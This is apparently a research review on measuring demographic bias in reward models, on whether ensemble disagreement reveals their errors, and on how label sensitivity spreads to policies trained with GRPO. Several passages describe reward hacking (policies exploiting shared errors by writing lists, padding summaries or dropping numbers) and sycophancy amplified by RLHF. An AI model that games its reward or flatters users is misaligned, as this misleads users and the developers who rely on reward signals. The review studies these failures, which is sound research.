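A tester can replace "man" with "woman" and leave the rest of the text intact. But dialect, formality or an anxious tone runs through a whole message, so the tester has to rewrite it, usually with a language model, and the rewrite changes other things as well. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected spelling mistakes, even when told to change only one attribute. If the reward model penalizes spelling mistakes, the tester will attribute the higher score to that attribute instead of the corrected spelling.

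Their solution is to rewrite twice. To measure the effect of an attribute on a response that has it, they remove the attribute, then ask the language model to put it back, and compare the two rewrites with each other. The original drops out. With Re(*y*, 0) for a version of response *y* without the attribute and Re(*y*, 1) for one with it, the estimate for one response is

$$\delta = R\big(x,\ \text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - R\big(x,\ \text{Re}(y,0)\big)$$

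Both versions have now been through the language model, so both have corrected spelling. Averaging δ over many responses gives the attribute's effect.

Reber and colleagues tested this on whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not affect its score. They added spelling mistakes only to reviews that did. One of these reviews scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also corrected the mistakes, which raised the score to −5.6. A second rewrite restored the vowel and also scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of 0. Over the whole dataset, the error of the single-rewrite estimate grew as the researchers added more spelling mistakes, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

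The proof that the method is unbiased assumes that the unwanted changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of the attribute. Reber and colleagues offer these as sufficient conditions and do not claim that every rewrite meets them.

The first assumption is a problem for the dialect translations of Mire and colleagues, which follow fixed grammar and spelling rules. In an earlier evaluation of the spelling rules, linguistics students who speak the dialect rated the results 4.7 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.0 for naturalness. The translation therefore makes only the dialect version awkward. Reversing the rules would restore the original text, so a second rewrite would not remove the bias. A language model that rewrites in both directions might do better, if it is equally fluent in both dialects.

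All 17 reward models favoured standard English over these translations, with effect sizes from 0.44 to 1.03. They disagreed on the human-written texts, where effect sizes ranged from 0.34 in favour of standard English to 0.65 against it. An ensemble of these models would therefore have shown a strong shared bias on the translations and disagreement on the human-written texts. The shared bias may partly reflect lower scores for awkward phrasing.

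Some effects of the translation were serious whatever their cause. One reward model scored a refusal higher when the user asked "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" After the question was translated to "What my partner iPhone PIN?" and both responses were translated too, it scored the response that gave a PIN higher. A prompt offset can't explain this reversal.

Mire and colleagues also found that the reward models favoured standard English responses even when the prompt was in African American Language. Whether that is a fault depends on what speakers of the dialect want from a chatbot, and some might find it insulting for a chatbot to imitate them. The researchers leave the question to future work with communities that speak the dialect.

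To apply RATE to users, a tester would rewrite the user's message instead of the response. The two rewrites would be different prompts, so the tester would have to compare preference shifts instead of scores.

### Agreeing with a group and reacting to its label

Other audits ask whose opinions a reward model shares. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, used PRISM, a dataset in which some 1,500 people from around the world rated chatbot responses and answered questions about themselves. For each demographic group, they calculated the agreement rate, which is the share of response pairs on which the reward model and the user prefer the same response. Their measure of unfairness is the difference between the groups with the highest and lowest rates:

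$$\Delta = \max_{s}\,\alpha(s) - \min_{s}\,\alpha(s)$$

where α(*s*) is the agreement rate for group *s*.

In nine public reward models, the difference was 8 to 16 percentage points for religion but 1 to 6 for gender. Part of this contrast may come from the measure, because the survey has many more religions than genders and some religions have few members, so chance alone will produce a wider range for religion.

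The reward model in this test scores the user's own prompts and never reads the user's survey answers. A group can therefore have a low agreement rate even if the reward model ignores every label, because the group's members ask different questions or like different answers.

How closely a reward model agrees with a group doesn't show whether it reacts to the group's label. Suppose a survey question has two possible answers, and a model's scores imply a 70% preference for the first, whoever is asking. If 70% of women and 30% of men choose that answer, the model matches women exactly and is 40 points off for men, even though it doesn't react to gender. Now suppose that a group is evenly split, and that adding the group's name to the prompt changes another model's preference for the first answer from 70% to 30%. That model is 20 points away from the group's opinion both before and after. An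 audit of agreement would find a large problem in the first model and no change in the second, whereas a label swap would find no reaction in the first and a large one in the second.

Li and colleagues had GPT-4o answer controversial questions as a member of each group, then fine-tuned two reward models to score these answers more equally while staying close to their original weights. The average difference in agreement between groups fell from 5.9 to 3.4 percentage points in one model and from 5.5 to 3.1 in the other, but accuracy on ordinary chat comparisons fell by 6 and 10 points. The data augmentation of Kumar and colleagues reduced accuracy very little, probably because it trains the model to ignore a sentence that has no bearing on quality. Equalising the scores of different answers makes the model ignore some of their content.

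In *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, Song, Yao and colleagues (2025) object to label swaps in general. They argue that users rarely state their demographic group and that different groups ask different questions, so a chatbot could treat both prompts in every swapped pair identically and still serve some groups worse. This is a fair criticism of label swaps as a complete test of fairness, but it matters less for the narrower aim of detecting arbitrary reactions to labels.

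Their alternative compares average scores between groups that ask different questions. They treated eight academic fields as the groups, took 2,000 papers from each, and had eight reward models score each paper's real abstract as a response to a request for an abstract. The average scores differed significantly between fields in every model, but the results don't show how much of the difference comes from prompt offsets and how much from judgments about quality.

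One of their measures also changes when a constant is added to every score, because it divides the largest difference between two groups by the average score. If two groups average 1 and 2, the measure gives 67%. If every score rises by 10, it gives 9%, although the reward model ranks everything as before. Song and colleagues rely on this measure to conclude that better reward models are fairer. The top-ranked model, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, did well on it with 12%, but had the second-largest group differences when they compared those differences with the variation within each group.

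The most relevant result for ensembles is that the models tended to favour the same fields. Five of the other seven models had averages that correlated with Nemotron's at above 0.8. The exceptions were ArmoRM (−0.26) and Eurus (−0.74). An ensemble of Nemotron and the five similar models would show little disagreement, whether the shared pattern is an unfair bias or a common way of scoring different subjects.

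*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) found a similar pattern in opinions. The study converted seven reward models' scores for each survey question's possible answers into probabilities, then compared these with the answers of 60 American demographic groups. A prompt offset cancels in this calculation because it multiplies every answer's weight by the same factor. The models differed in how closely they matched people overall, but they ranked the groups in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The order was most consistent for income (0.91) and least consistent for citizenship (0.05).

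The same study also tested labels in the prompt. Elle described the user's group in three ways, including a short biography and an instruction to answer as a member of the group, and checked whether the reward models moved closer to that group's real opinions. They barely did, with effect sizes between 0.06 and 0.15, and most models matched a group better without the label. Any effect the labels had rarely brought the models closer to the people described, though the labels could still have changed preferences considerably, as the example of the evenly split group shows.

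A second test suggests that the labels did affect the reward models, but in different directions. Elle gave five of the models a choice between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences, with demographic labels in the prompt. One model, Beaver, chose the stereotype significantly more often in 73% of the tests and never significantly less often. OpenAssistant's DeBERTa model, probably the one that Harry and colleagues used, chose the anti-stereotype significantly more often in 72% of the tests and never significantly less often. Without labels, both models had been roughly indifferent.

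This conflict is over choices between responses to the same prompt, so it can't be an artefact of offsets. The evidence is indirect, because the significance tests compare the two kinds of choice under the labels and don't measure the change from the unlabelled prompts. Beaver and DeBERTa also differ in base model and data, so the cause of the conflict is unknown.

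## Ensemble experiments on whether disagreement predicts error

A conflict like the one between Beaver and DeBERTa helps a tester only if disagreement between reward models predicts error. Researchers have tested this on ordinary comparisons, where the question is which of two answers is better, but apparently not on label swaps. On ordinary comparisons, disagreement predicts errors better than chance but misses most of them. How many it misses depends largely on what the ensemble members have in common.

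### How researchers build an ensemble

Ensembles are the most common way to measure a reward model's uncertainty, according to *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares several methods. The usual measure is the variance among the members' scores.

| What differs between members | What members share | Cost of each extra member |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning seed | Base model and preference data | One fine-tuning run |
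| Pretraining run | Preference data and the source of the pretraining text | A whole new language model |
| Preference data, split into separate parts | Usually the base model | One fine-tuning run, on less data |
| Output layer only (the "head") | Everything below the output layer | Almost nothing |

*RewardUQ* also lists variants that need less compute. Some teams give each ensemble member a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a shared network. Others run one network several times, randomly switching off different parts each time.

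To train a policy, developers have to combine the members' scores into one reward. They can take the mean or the minimum, or they can subtract a penalty for disagreement from the mean:

$$R(x,y) = \bar{r}(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(r_m(x,y) - \bar{r}(x,y)\big)^2$$

Suppose three members score response A at 6, 2 and 1, and all three score response B at 2. A has the higher mean (3 against 2), but B has the higher minimum (2 against 1). With λ at 0.5, B also has the higher penalised mean (2 against 0.67), because A's high average depends on one member's score of 6.

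Prompt offsets can spoil the last two methods. If one member's offset for a prompt is −10, that member will probably supply the minimum for every response, and the other members will have no influence. Offsets also add to the variance, so members that rank every answer identically can appear to disagree. The mean is safe because the offsets add the same constant to every response's average. *Helping or Herding?* deals with the problem by adding a small penalty to the Bradley-Terry loss:

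$$\eta\,\big(r(x,y^{+}) + r(x,y^{-})\big)^2$$

This pulls the two scores in each training pair towards equal and opposite values. It would also make score gaps easier to interpret. If the two scores were exactly opposite under both labels, the score gap for response A would be half the preference shift, with no offset. But the penalty applies only to prompts in the training data, so the scores may not be opposite under a label that never appears there.

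### Two experiments from 2023

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on identical data with different seeds. They used a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges, both to label the training comparisons and to evaluate the results. The five ensemble members were much smaller, usually with 44 million parameters. In some runs, they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators.

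They then used the ensemble either to pick the best of up to 12,500 responses or to train a policy with PPO. For picking responses, all three ways of combining scores beat the average single member, by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, however, the mean eventually began to select responses that the gold model scored lower, while the minimum and the penalised mean avoided this decline. Under PPO, those two methods prevented it only with a small penalty for drifting from the starting model.

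The experiment gives indirect evidence that disagreement accompanies error. When PPO maximised the mean score with clean labels, the variance among the ensemble members almost tripled during training, so the policy moved towards responses on which the members disagreed. With noisy labels, the variance grew about 2.5 times when PPO maximised the mean, but only about 20% when it maximised the penalised mean. Because the experiment treated the gold model's scores as correct, it could not detect any prejudice in the gold model itself.

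*Helping or Herding?* reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preference data. Researchers at Google pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, changing only the seed, which also determined the sample of pretraining text. They fine-tuned each model five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. On data similar to their training data, the 25 models had nearly the same accuracy, with a standard deviation of at most 0.8 percentage points across the two tasks with preference data.

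The differences emerged when one reward model chose the best of several new responses and the others scored its choice. Reward models from the same pretraining run as the chooser scored that response much higher than models from other runs did, and the gap remained in larger models. This is probably because fine-tuned copies of one language model share its internal representation of text, so they extrapolate similarly where the preference data give no guidance.

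Ensembles with more varied members also worked better. When summarizing Reddit posts, the summary selected by a single reward model of the largest size beat the starting model's summary 85.3% of the time. Ensembles of five reward models raised this to 87.3% when the members came from different fine-tuning seeds, and to 90% when they came from different pretraining runs.

Even the members from different pretraining runs shared some errors, which the policies learned to exploit:

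- Assistants trained for helpfulness wrote about half of their answers as lists, although only about 8% of the answers in the preference data had that form.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied much more of the original text.
- News summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong.

The researchers suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the decision boundary but underestimate it for text far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. This is a particular concern for user labels. If the preference data rarely contain a psychological profile, members could agree about it merely because they extrapolate in the same way.

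*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that a policy trained on an ensemble's mean score approaches the ideal policy as the ensemble grows, provided the members' errors average out. The shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n* for *n* members. If the members share a bias, the policy instead approaches the one that best satisfies that bias.

### Five models trained on separate data

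The most direct recent test is in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* by Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026). They fine-tuned five copies of a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on sets of about 10,000 comparisons each, with no prompts shared between sets. Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, labeled the better response in each comparison. Each copy reads two responses and outputs the probability that the first is better, so prompt offsets do not arise.

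Individual members were right on 74.1% to 75.2% of 37,614 new comparisons, and their average prediction was right on 75.7%. Formenti and colleagues sorted the comparisons by the variance of the members' five probabilities. The ensemble's accuracy was 92.0% in the tenth with the lowest variance and fell with each successive tenth, to 59.4% in the tenth with the highest.

Disagreement within the ensemble is clearly related to error, but it is a weak filter. A developer who sent the most disputed tenth of comparisons to human annotators would find errors in 40.6% of them, compared with 24.3% overall, but would catch only about a sixth of all errors. When a comparison the ensemble got wrong was paired with one it got right, the ensemble's variance was higher on the wrong one 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

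The closeness of the ensemble's average probability to 50% is a simpler measure than disagreement, and it predicted error better. It picked out the wrong comparison 70.7% of the time, and 47.5% of the tenth of cases closest to 50% were errors. A single reward model also produces such a probability, so some of the errors that disagreement predicts may be predictable without an ensemble.

Part of the link between variance and error may come from converting margins to probabilities, because the conversion curve is steepest at 50%. If two members' margins differ by 0.4, their probabilities differ by about 10 percentage points near 50% but by less than 4 near 90%. The same disagreement about margins therefore produces more variance on close calls, which are also the comparisons models most often get wrong. A tester who measures reactions to labels can avoid this effect by comparing preference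 shifts instead of changes in probability.

Formenti and colleagues also trained two language models to play a game. One writes a response that is hard to disagree about, and the other answers with a response meant to make the ensemble disagree. Training raised the average variance from 0.0051 to 0.0139. On the trained models' comparisons, the ensemble was again wrong more often when its members disagreed (29.7%, against 19.4% for the whole set). But its error rate was higher still, 34.3%, on comparisons written by the untrained models, which provoked less disagreement. Many of those may have been near-ties, where members can agree that the two responses are about equally good and still prefer the wrong one.

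Disagreement can therefore rank comparisons within one set by how likely they are to be wrong, but it can still mislead a tester who compares two sets. An ensemble could disagree more on prompts with a user label than on prompts without one, even if the labelled prompts don't contain more errors.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) tested several measures on three preference datasets. Predictions were generally more reliable for the cases where an ensemble was most certain than for randomly chosen cases, but the size of the benefit varied between datasets and metrics.

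### Ten heads on one network

Training five or ten full reward models takes a lot of compute, so a popular shortcut is to give one network several heads. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, first trained a complete reward model from Gemma 2B, a small Google language model. They then attached nine more heads, froze the rest of the network, and trained only the ten heads on the same preference data. Each head has 2,048 weights, so the ensemble has 20,480 trainable weights. It takes up about 9 gigabytes on disk, while ten separate models would need about 90.

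As in the same team's 2024 experiment, the ten models differed in both their scores and the margins between responses, so offsets in their scores cannot explain all of the disagreement.

For user labels, the shared network is a serious limitation. It turns each prompt and response into a list of 2,048 numbers, *h*(*x*, *y*), and head *m* computes a weighted sum of them with its own weights *w<sub>m</sub>*. For a swap from prompt *x* to prompt *x*′, the head's preference shift is

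$$\Delta_m = w_m \cdot \Big[\big(h(x',A) - h(x',B)\big) - \big(h(x,A) - h(x,B)\big)\Big]$$

The bracketed term is the same for all ten heads. If the network learned an exaggerated response to the word "woman", every head gets that exaggeration as input, and the heads can differ only in how they weight it. Their disagreement therefore can't show how another network would have represented the label.

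The disagreement may also be weak evidence about the last layer. With the network frozen, the Bradley-Terry loss is convex in a head's weights, so it has no separate local minima where different heads could settle. Heads trained long enough on the same data should normally end up with nearly the same weights. These heads trained for only half a pass through the data, so much of their disagreement is probably left over from their random starting weights.

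The variance was still somewhat useful in training. Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 policies from GPT-2, a small, old language model, with ordinary PPO, and another 80 with a version that discouraged changes where the heads disagreed. A larger reward model judged the results. With ordinary PPO, 29% of policies did worse than the starting model, compared with 5% for the modified version, while average quality was about the same. They kept both groups at similar distances from the starting model, so smaller changes overall are unlikely to explain the difference.

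### How much error the members share

Low diversity can also affect ensembles of separate models. In August 2026, Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculated how much of the members' error disagreement can reveal. If *J* reward models have errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the ensemble is worth only

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

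independent models. If their prompt offsets are also the same, the expected disagreement is

$$\mathbb{E}[D] = \sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}\,(1-\rho)$$

In their test of public reward models, an ensemble of four was equivalent to about 1.5 independent models. If the models' errors have equal variance, their average correlation is about 0.56. Only a third of the error variance then appears as disagreement, while the other two thirds remains in the ensemble's average. Adding similar models would hardly help, because at that correlation even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones.

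In a further test, an ensemble of five reward models chose among 32 answers to school mathematics problems. The ensemble picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than its members did individually, on average. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores was reliably better than taking the mean. The model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems, so the result may not apply to stronger models.

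Calculating the correlation between errors requires a standard of quality, and the choice of standard matters. Afrin and Shihab scored the same answers with two reward models outside the ensemble. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. They also prove that random noise in the standard looks exactly like an error shared by all the members. This also weakens Formenti and colleagues' figures, because some of their ensemble's apparent errors may be mistakes by DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

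On invariant pairs, any shift in an ensemble member's preference is an error, so a tester can calculate the correlations between members' errors without a separate standard of correctness. If ten reward models turned out to provide no more evidence than two independent ones on label swaps, the tester would know that nine matching reactions were much weaker evidence than nine independent ones.

### When people disagree too

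In all these experiments, one response counts as better than the other. When people judge responses, there is often no fact about which is better. On average, 63% of annotators sided with the majority in MultiPref, one of four datasets used in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, and 84% did in the dataset with the most agreement.

The eight reward models in that study disagree by design. Suppose annotators split 60–40 in favour of response A. A single reward model has to favour one response, which amounts to predicting a 100–0 split, so its squared error is at least 0.16. Two reward models with opposite preferences, weighted 0.6 and 0.4, would match the annotators exactly. The researchers fitted the first model to the observed vote shares, then trained each new one on the error left by the existing ensemble. On responses to new prompts, ensembles of two to four models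 usually matched the votes better than any single model could, and the gains tapered off after about six.

This ensemble was built to capture information in its disagreement, and a developer who treated that disagreement as error would lose the information. But if five of eight reward models shift towards a bolder answer for men on the blind-date question and three shift the other way, the developer can't tell from the shifts alone whether the models split because people disagree about what such a user needs or because the models had different random seeds.

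The ensemble members also don't necessarily correspond to groups of people. Suppose annotators split evenly on two questions. One camp might prefer the bold answer to both, and the other the cautious answer to both. Or each camp might prefer the bold answer to one question and the cautious answer to the other, but disagree over which. The vote shares are the same in both cases, and the study points out that infinitely many mixtures of preferences can produce them.

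Comparing the ensemble with human votes would help show whether the models' disagreement reflects disagreement among people, provided that several people had judged each comparison while seeing the user label. If it does, the models should disagree more where the annotators were more divided. Even a good match would not be conclusive, because models that differ only by accident may also disagree most on close calls.

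### Label swaps remain untested

As of early December 2026, no published study appeared to have taken an ensemble whose members differ in one known respect and tested it on prompts that differ only in a user label. Harry and colleagues compared three public reward models that differ in nearly every respect, and Demir and colleagues ran their swaps on only one model. Kumar and colleagues came closest by varying only the base model, but they put the label before the response.

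Studies of related biases suggest that the members of such an ensemble might disagree on some biases and share others. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) fine-tuned language models three times with different seeds and measured their cognitive biases. For some biases, one seed gave a score near zero and another a much higher one, but the averages over the seeds followed a stable pattern. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, by contrast, all the reward models in one comparison leaned the same way on sentences about gender, and all leaned the opposite way on sentences about religion. The same study found that rescoring identical inputs with a different batch size changed between 0.2% and 4.3% of choices, so a tester can expect a few conflicts in sign from rounding alone.

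*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) had several leading language models answer surveys as personas, changing one demographic detail at a time. The models reproduced the direction and rough size of real differences between people with different roles and education, but they also showed a small gender effect that was absent from the human data. Their answers were so similar that combining them matched the human data worse than any single model did. The study tested language models answering as personas rather than reward models judging answers for a user, but disagreement between models would miss a shared reaction like the gender effect.

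The accuracy figures for ordinary comparisons do not carry over to label swaps. A preference shift is the difference between two margins, and a member's errors on two nearly identical prompts may largely cancel. If the margins under each label vary between members with variance *v*, and a member's two margins have a correlation of *r*, the variance of the shifts is

$$\text{Var}(\Delta) = 2v(1-r)$$

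With a correlation of 0.95, the variance of the shifts is only a tenth of the variance of the margins. The members of an ensemble could disagree strongly about which rice answer is better and still react to "I am a woman" in nearly the same way, so the tester has to measure disagreement in the shifts.

These experiments still give a reason to distrust agreement among similar ensemble members, such as heads on one network or models trained from one base model with different seeds.

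A better test is already possible because Google published all 15 pretrained models from *Helping or Herding?*, five at each size. A tester could fine-tune each one with five seeds, run the same label swaps on all 25 reward models of a given size, and compare how much the shifts vary within a pretraining run and between runs. If the five reward models from each run shifted in the same direction, but that direction differed between runs, it would depend on random variation in pretraining. An ensemble that varied only the fine-tuning seed could not detect this. The published models are T5 models, which are old and small by current standards, so the result would need checking on a modern reward model.

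## Reinforcement learning experiments on whether label sensitivity reaches the trained model

When developers use a reward model for reinforcement learning, its reaction to a user label affects the chatbot's users only if the policy learns it. In October 2026, Demir and colleagues measured how one reward model reacted to race and gender labels, then trained a policy with GRPO against a Skywork reward model. During training, the policy's answers to matched prompts grew further apart, and none of the four remedies they tried fully prevented this.

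### One reward model under swapped labels

Demir and colleagues tested the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a successor to the Skywork model in Harry and colleagues' experiment. For each prompt in the invariant pairs, they sampled 16 responses from their starting policy and scored each one under both versions of the prompt. They kept only responses without words, such as "she" or "Black", that would have to change with the label, so both scores were for exactly the same text.

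The same response scored higher under the white prompt in 69.0% of comparisons, with an average score gap of 0.243. It scored higher under the male prompt in 73.8%, with an average gap of 0.236. The responses were then separated by the prompt the policy had been answering, to see how much of this would matter in GRPO.

| | Race (white minus black) | Gender (male minus female) |
|---|---|---|
| Gap for responses to the white or male prompt | +0.331 | +0.379 |
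| Gap for responses to the black or female prompt | +0.153 | +0.088 |
| Half the sum: the constant | 0.242 | 0.234 |
| Half the difference: the own-prompt bonus | 0.089 | 0.146 |

GRPO cancels the constant because it is added to every response under the white or male prompt, regardless of which prompt the response was written for. The own-prompt bonus still affects training because it raises the reward for responses written for the current prompt relative to those written for the other prompt.

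The bonus is half the average shift in preference. Let A be a typical response to the white prompt and B a typical response to the black prompt. Changing the prompt from black to white raises A's score by 0.331 and B's by 0.153, so the margin between them shifts by 0.178 towards A. The same calculation for gender gives a shift of 0.291.

This average captures only one kind of preference shift. If the reward model favoured longer answers for men and shorter ones for women, the policy would learn that too under GRPO, but the bonus would not reflect it unless the starting policy already wrote longer answers for men. The individual gaps could include such effects, since they averaged 0.508 in absolute value for race, twice the signed average, though some of that spread may come from offsets that differ between prompts. The bonus may also be an underestimate because the test excluded responses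 that mention race or gender, which are probably the most tailored.

### How a small shift can grow in training

A preference shift of 0.2 or 0.3 sounds small. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how far such a preference can move a policy. They analysed the ideal result of RLHF, the policy that best balances high reward against distance from the starting policy. If a share *p* of the starting policy's responses to a prompt show some behaviour, training changes that share by

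$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

Here *m*₁ is the average of *e*<sup>βr</sup> over responses with the behaviour, *m*₀ is the average over responses without it, and *Z* is the average over all responses. The number β sets how strongly training favours high-reward responses. A prompt offset multiplies *m*₁, *m*₀ and *Z* by the same factor, so it has no effect.

In an invented example, a policy gives bold investment advice half the time, to men and women alike. The reward model scores bold advice 0.2 above cautious advice for men and 0.2 below it for women. With β at 5, the trained policy gives bold advice to 73% of men and 27% of women. If the starting policy gave bold advice only 1% of the time, the figures would be 2.7% and 0.4%. Training can create a clear difference between groups even in a rare behaviour, though it can't amplify a behaviour the policy never shows.

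Demir and colleagues penalized departures from the starting policy very weakly in their experiment, with a coefficient of 0.001. This corresponds to a β of roughly 1,000, at which even small margins would determine nearly every answer if training ran to completion.

### What ordinary GRPO did to the policy

Demir and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open language model, on 10,000 prompts from conversations that never referred to a person, to remove as much bias as they could. They then trained it for 1,000 GRPO steps on invariant pairs. They repeated each method four times, each time holding out a different quarter of the data for testing.

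They tested the policies in three main ways:

- DiscrimEval asks for yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. The measure is how much the log odds of "yes" change with the person's race or gender.
- Difference Awareness is a multiple-choice test. Here they used the 698 questions on which the right answer is to treat both groups equally.
- Three language models graded open-ended answers for whether the advice, the tone and the assumed ability of the user would stay the same under a label swap, and whether the answer commented on race or gender without being asked.

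After ordinary GRPO, the policy wrote answers that the reward model rated as more helpful on separate prompts that mention nobody. But it also had the largest gap on DiscrimEval, the lowest accuracy on Difference Awareness and the lowest grades on all four open-ended criteria. When asked how to help a white grandmother find a Medicare plan, one trained policy gave general advice. For a black grandmother, it added that she needed "culturally competent, patient-centered support" and suggested searching for a "Black Medicare navigator".

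A fourth test, BBQ, which uses multiple-choice questions designed to elicit stereotypes, did not detect the problem. The policy trained with ordinary GRPO looked less biased on BBQ than the starting policy.

The best evidence that the reward model contributed comes from comparing the scores, under the same prompt, of answers written for the group in the prompt and word-swapped answers written for the other group. The two sets scored almost the same before training, but after ordinary GRPO the answers written for the group in the prompt scored clearly higher. The policy had learned to write the tailored answers to which the reward model gives higher scores.

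The experiment had no run with a reward model that ignored the labels, so it can't show how much of the change came from the reward model's sensitivity. Some of it might have come from associations that Qwen3 learned in pretraining and that any reinforcement learning could bring back. The DiscrimEval gap could also grow without any new bias. If training makes a policy more decisive, log odds of 1.0 and 0.9 might become 3.0 and 2.7, which would triple the gap. A useful control would delete the label from the prompt before the reward model scores the response, but still show the label to the policy.

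### Four remedies

All four remedies leave the reward model as it is and change the training signal for the policy.

Response matching penalises the policy when its predictions for the next token differ between the two prompts. With *q<sub>t</sub>* and *q<sub>t</sub>*′ for the predictions at position *t*, a response of *T* tokens adds this penalty to the GRPO loss:

$$\frac{\lambda}{T}\Big[D(q_1, q_1') + \dots + D(q_T, q_T')\Big]$$

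Here *D* measures the difference between two distributions, and λ was 0.1. The penalty worked well on multiple-choice tests, where the answer is a single letter. It worked less well on long answers, because it is averaged over all tokens and a short phrase about race adds little to the average. After such a phrase, the two answers tended to diverge. When both users asked how to reach a savings goal, for example, the white user got a section on finding extra sources of income, and the black user got one on black-led institutions and churches.

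Reward symmetrization scores each response under both prompts, swapping demographic words where necessary, and averages the two scores. Prompt offsets cancel when responses to the same prompt are compared, because each response receives the same average of the two offsets. But averaging doesn't penalise a difference between the two scores, so a response that scores 10 and 2, for an average of 6, beats one that scores 5 and 5.

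Policies trained this way added whole paragraphs of commentary. One told a woman that fixed-rate mortgages were safer for women because of their lower incomes and career breaks, while a man who asked the same question got a neutral comparison. Demir and colleagues suspect that such commentary scores well under both prompts. The word swap would help, because it turns advice tailored to women into advice tailored to men before the reward model scores it under the male prompt.

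Reward expectation matching penalises half the squared difference between the average scores of the answers to the two prompts, μ and μ′. In practice, it changes the reward for each response *i* to the first prompt to

$$g_i - \alpha\,(a_i - b)\,(s_i - a_i)$$

where *g<sub>i</sub>* is the usual standardised reward, *s<sub>i</sub>* is the response's raw score, *a<sub>i</sub>* is the average score of the other responses to that prompt, and *b* is the average for the second prompt. If the first group's answers score higher on average, its best answers lose reward. The weakness is that μ and μ′ contain different prompt offsets. With the constant of 0.24 that they measured, identical answers to black and white users would still show a difference, and the penalty would push the policy to write worse answers for white users to remove it. Policies trained this way still gave different advice to the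 two groups and framed some answers around identity or diversity.

The transformed version swaps the demographic words, then makes the comparison under one prompt at a time, so the offsets cancel. Its open-ended answers earned the highest grades, and most of their remaining faults were unnecessary comments or disclaimers. On the Medicare question, its answers scored 95 out of 100, compared with 47 for ordinary GRPO.

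All four remedies slowed the growth of bias, but none kept the policy as invariant as it was at the start. Even with the transformed version, answers written for the group in the prompt scored 0.41 to 0.97 higher after training than word-swapped answers written for the other group. For responses without demographic words, the average of this difference over the two groups equals the own-prompt bonus, which was about 0.09 and 0.15 before training. The difference appears to have grown several times over, though the comparison is rough because the two measurements cover different responses.

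One reason is that the reward model still favoured tailored answers throughout training, and the two expectation-matching methods only add a correction to that reward. Strengthening the correction by doubling α from 0.1 to 0.2 in the transformed version narrowed the DiscrimEval gap but lowered the reward, the accuracy on Difference Awareness and the grades for open-ended answers. Both methods also match only averages, so the answers can still differ in ways that leave the average score unchanged. The starting policy was also hard to match, because it was invariant but, as Demir and colleagues describe it, unhelpful.

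The remedies helped less when training included other kinds of prompt, as it would in practice. In a second set of runs, Demir and colleagues mixed invariant pairs with dependent pairs and prompts that mention nobody. They applied reward symmetrization or the transformed method only to the invariant pairs. Open-ended answers to invariant pairs were better than with ordinary GRPO, and answers to dependent pairs kept their quality. But the DiscrimEval gap ended at the same level with or without a remedy, and the transformed method did worse on questions where the groups should be treated differently.

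The study covers one small policy and one comparison each for race and gender. The three AI judges gave identical ratings 81% of the time on invariant pairs, but their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.26 (1 is perfect), partly because most ratings were near the top of the scale. Each judge also read one answer at a time and had to imagine its counterpart. The classes are also open to dispute. For example, a reference to a real Medicare service for black seniors might be useful to the person asking.

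The study used only one reward model, so it can show that sensitivity spreads to a policy but not that the sensitivity was arbitrary. The own-prompt bonus may not be an accident of training. People usually prefer answers that use the details of a prompt, so a reward model could learn to reward the use of any detail, including race and gender, and would probably learn this again if retrained. An ensemble would then show agreement. The constant preference for white and male prompts might more easily be an accident, but it does not affect GRPO training.

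### Changing the reward model instead

Developers could also make the reward model less sensitive, as Kumar and colleagues did by adding training comparisons. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) gives a theorem that a policy trained on a reward model with fairness constraints will be at least as fair as one trained on an ordinary reward model, apart from a small error term. The constraints concern how strongly the reward model favours the preferred answer in each demographic group, not label swaps. The paper's experiments don't test the theorem, because they used the reward model to choose between answers rather than to train a policy.

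*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) trained policies and, unlike Demir and colleagues, varied the reward model. In its dataset, users suggested a correct answer but said they were unsure. The phrase "Yes, you are right." opened the preferred response 80% of the time and the rejected one 20% of the time. After PPO with an ordinary reward model, all 50 sampled responses contained the phrase for 92.67% of test prompts. With a reward model that had been penalised during training for relying on the phrase, the figure was 19.78%. The starting policy already tended to use the phrase, and the choice of reward model largely determined whether it kept doing so.

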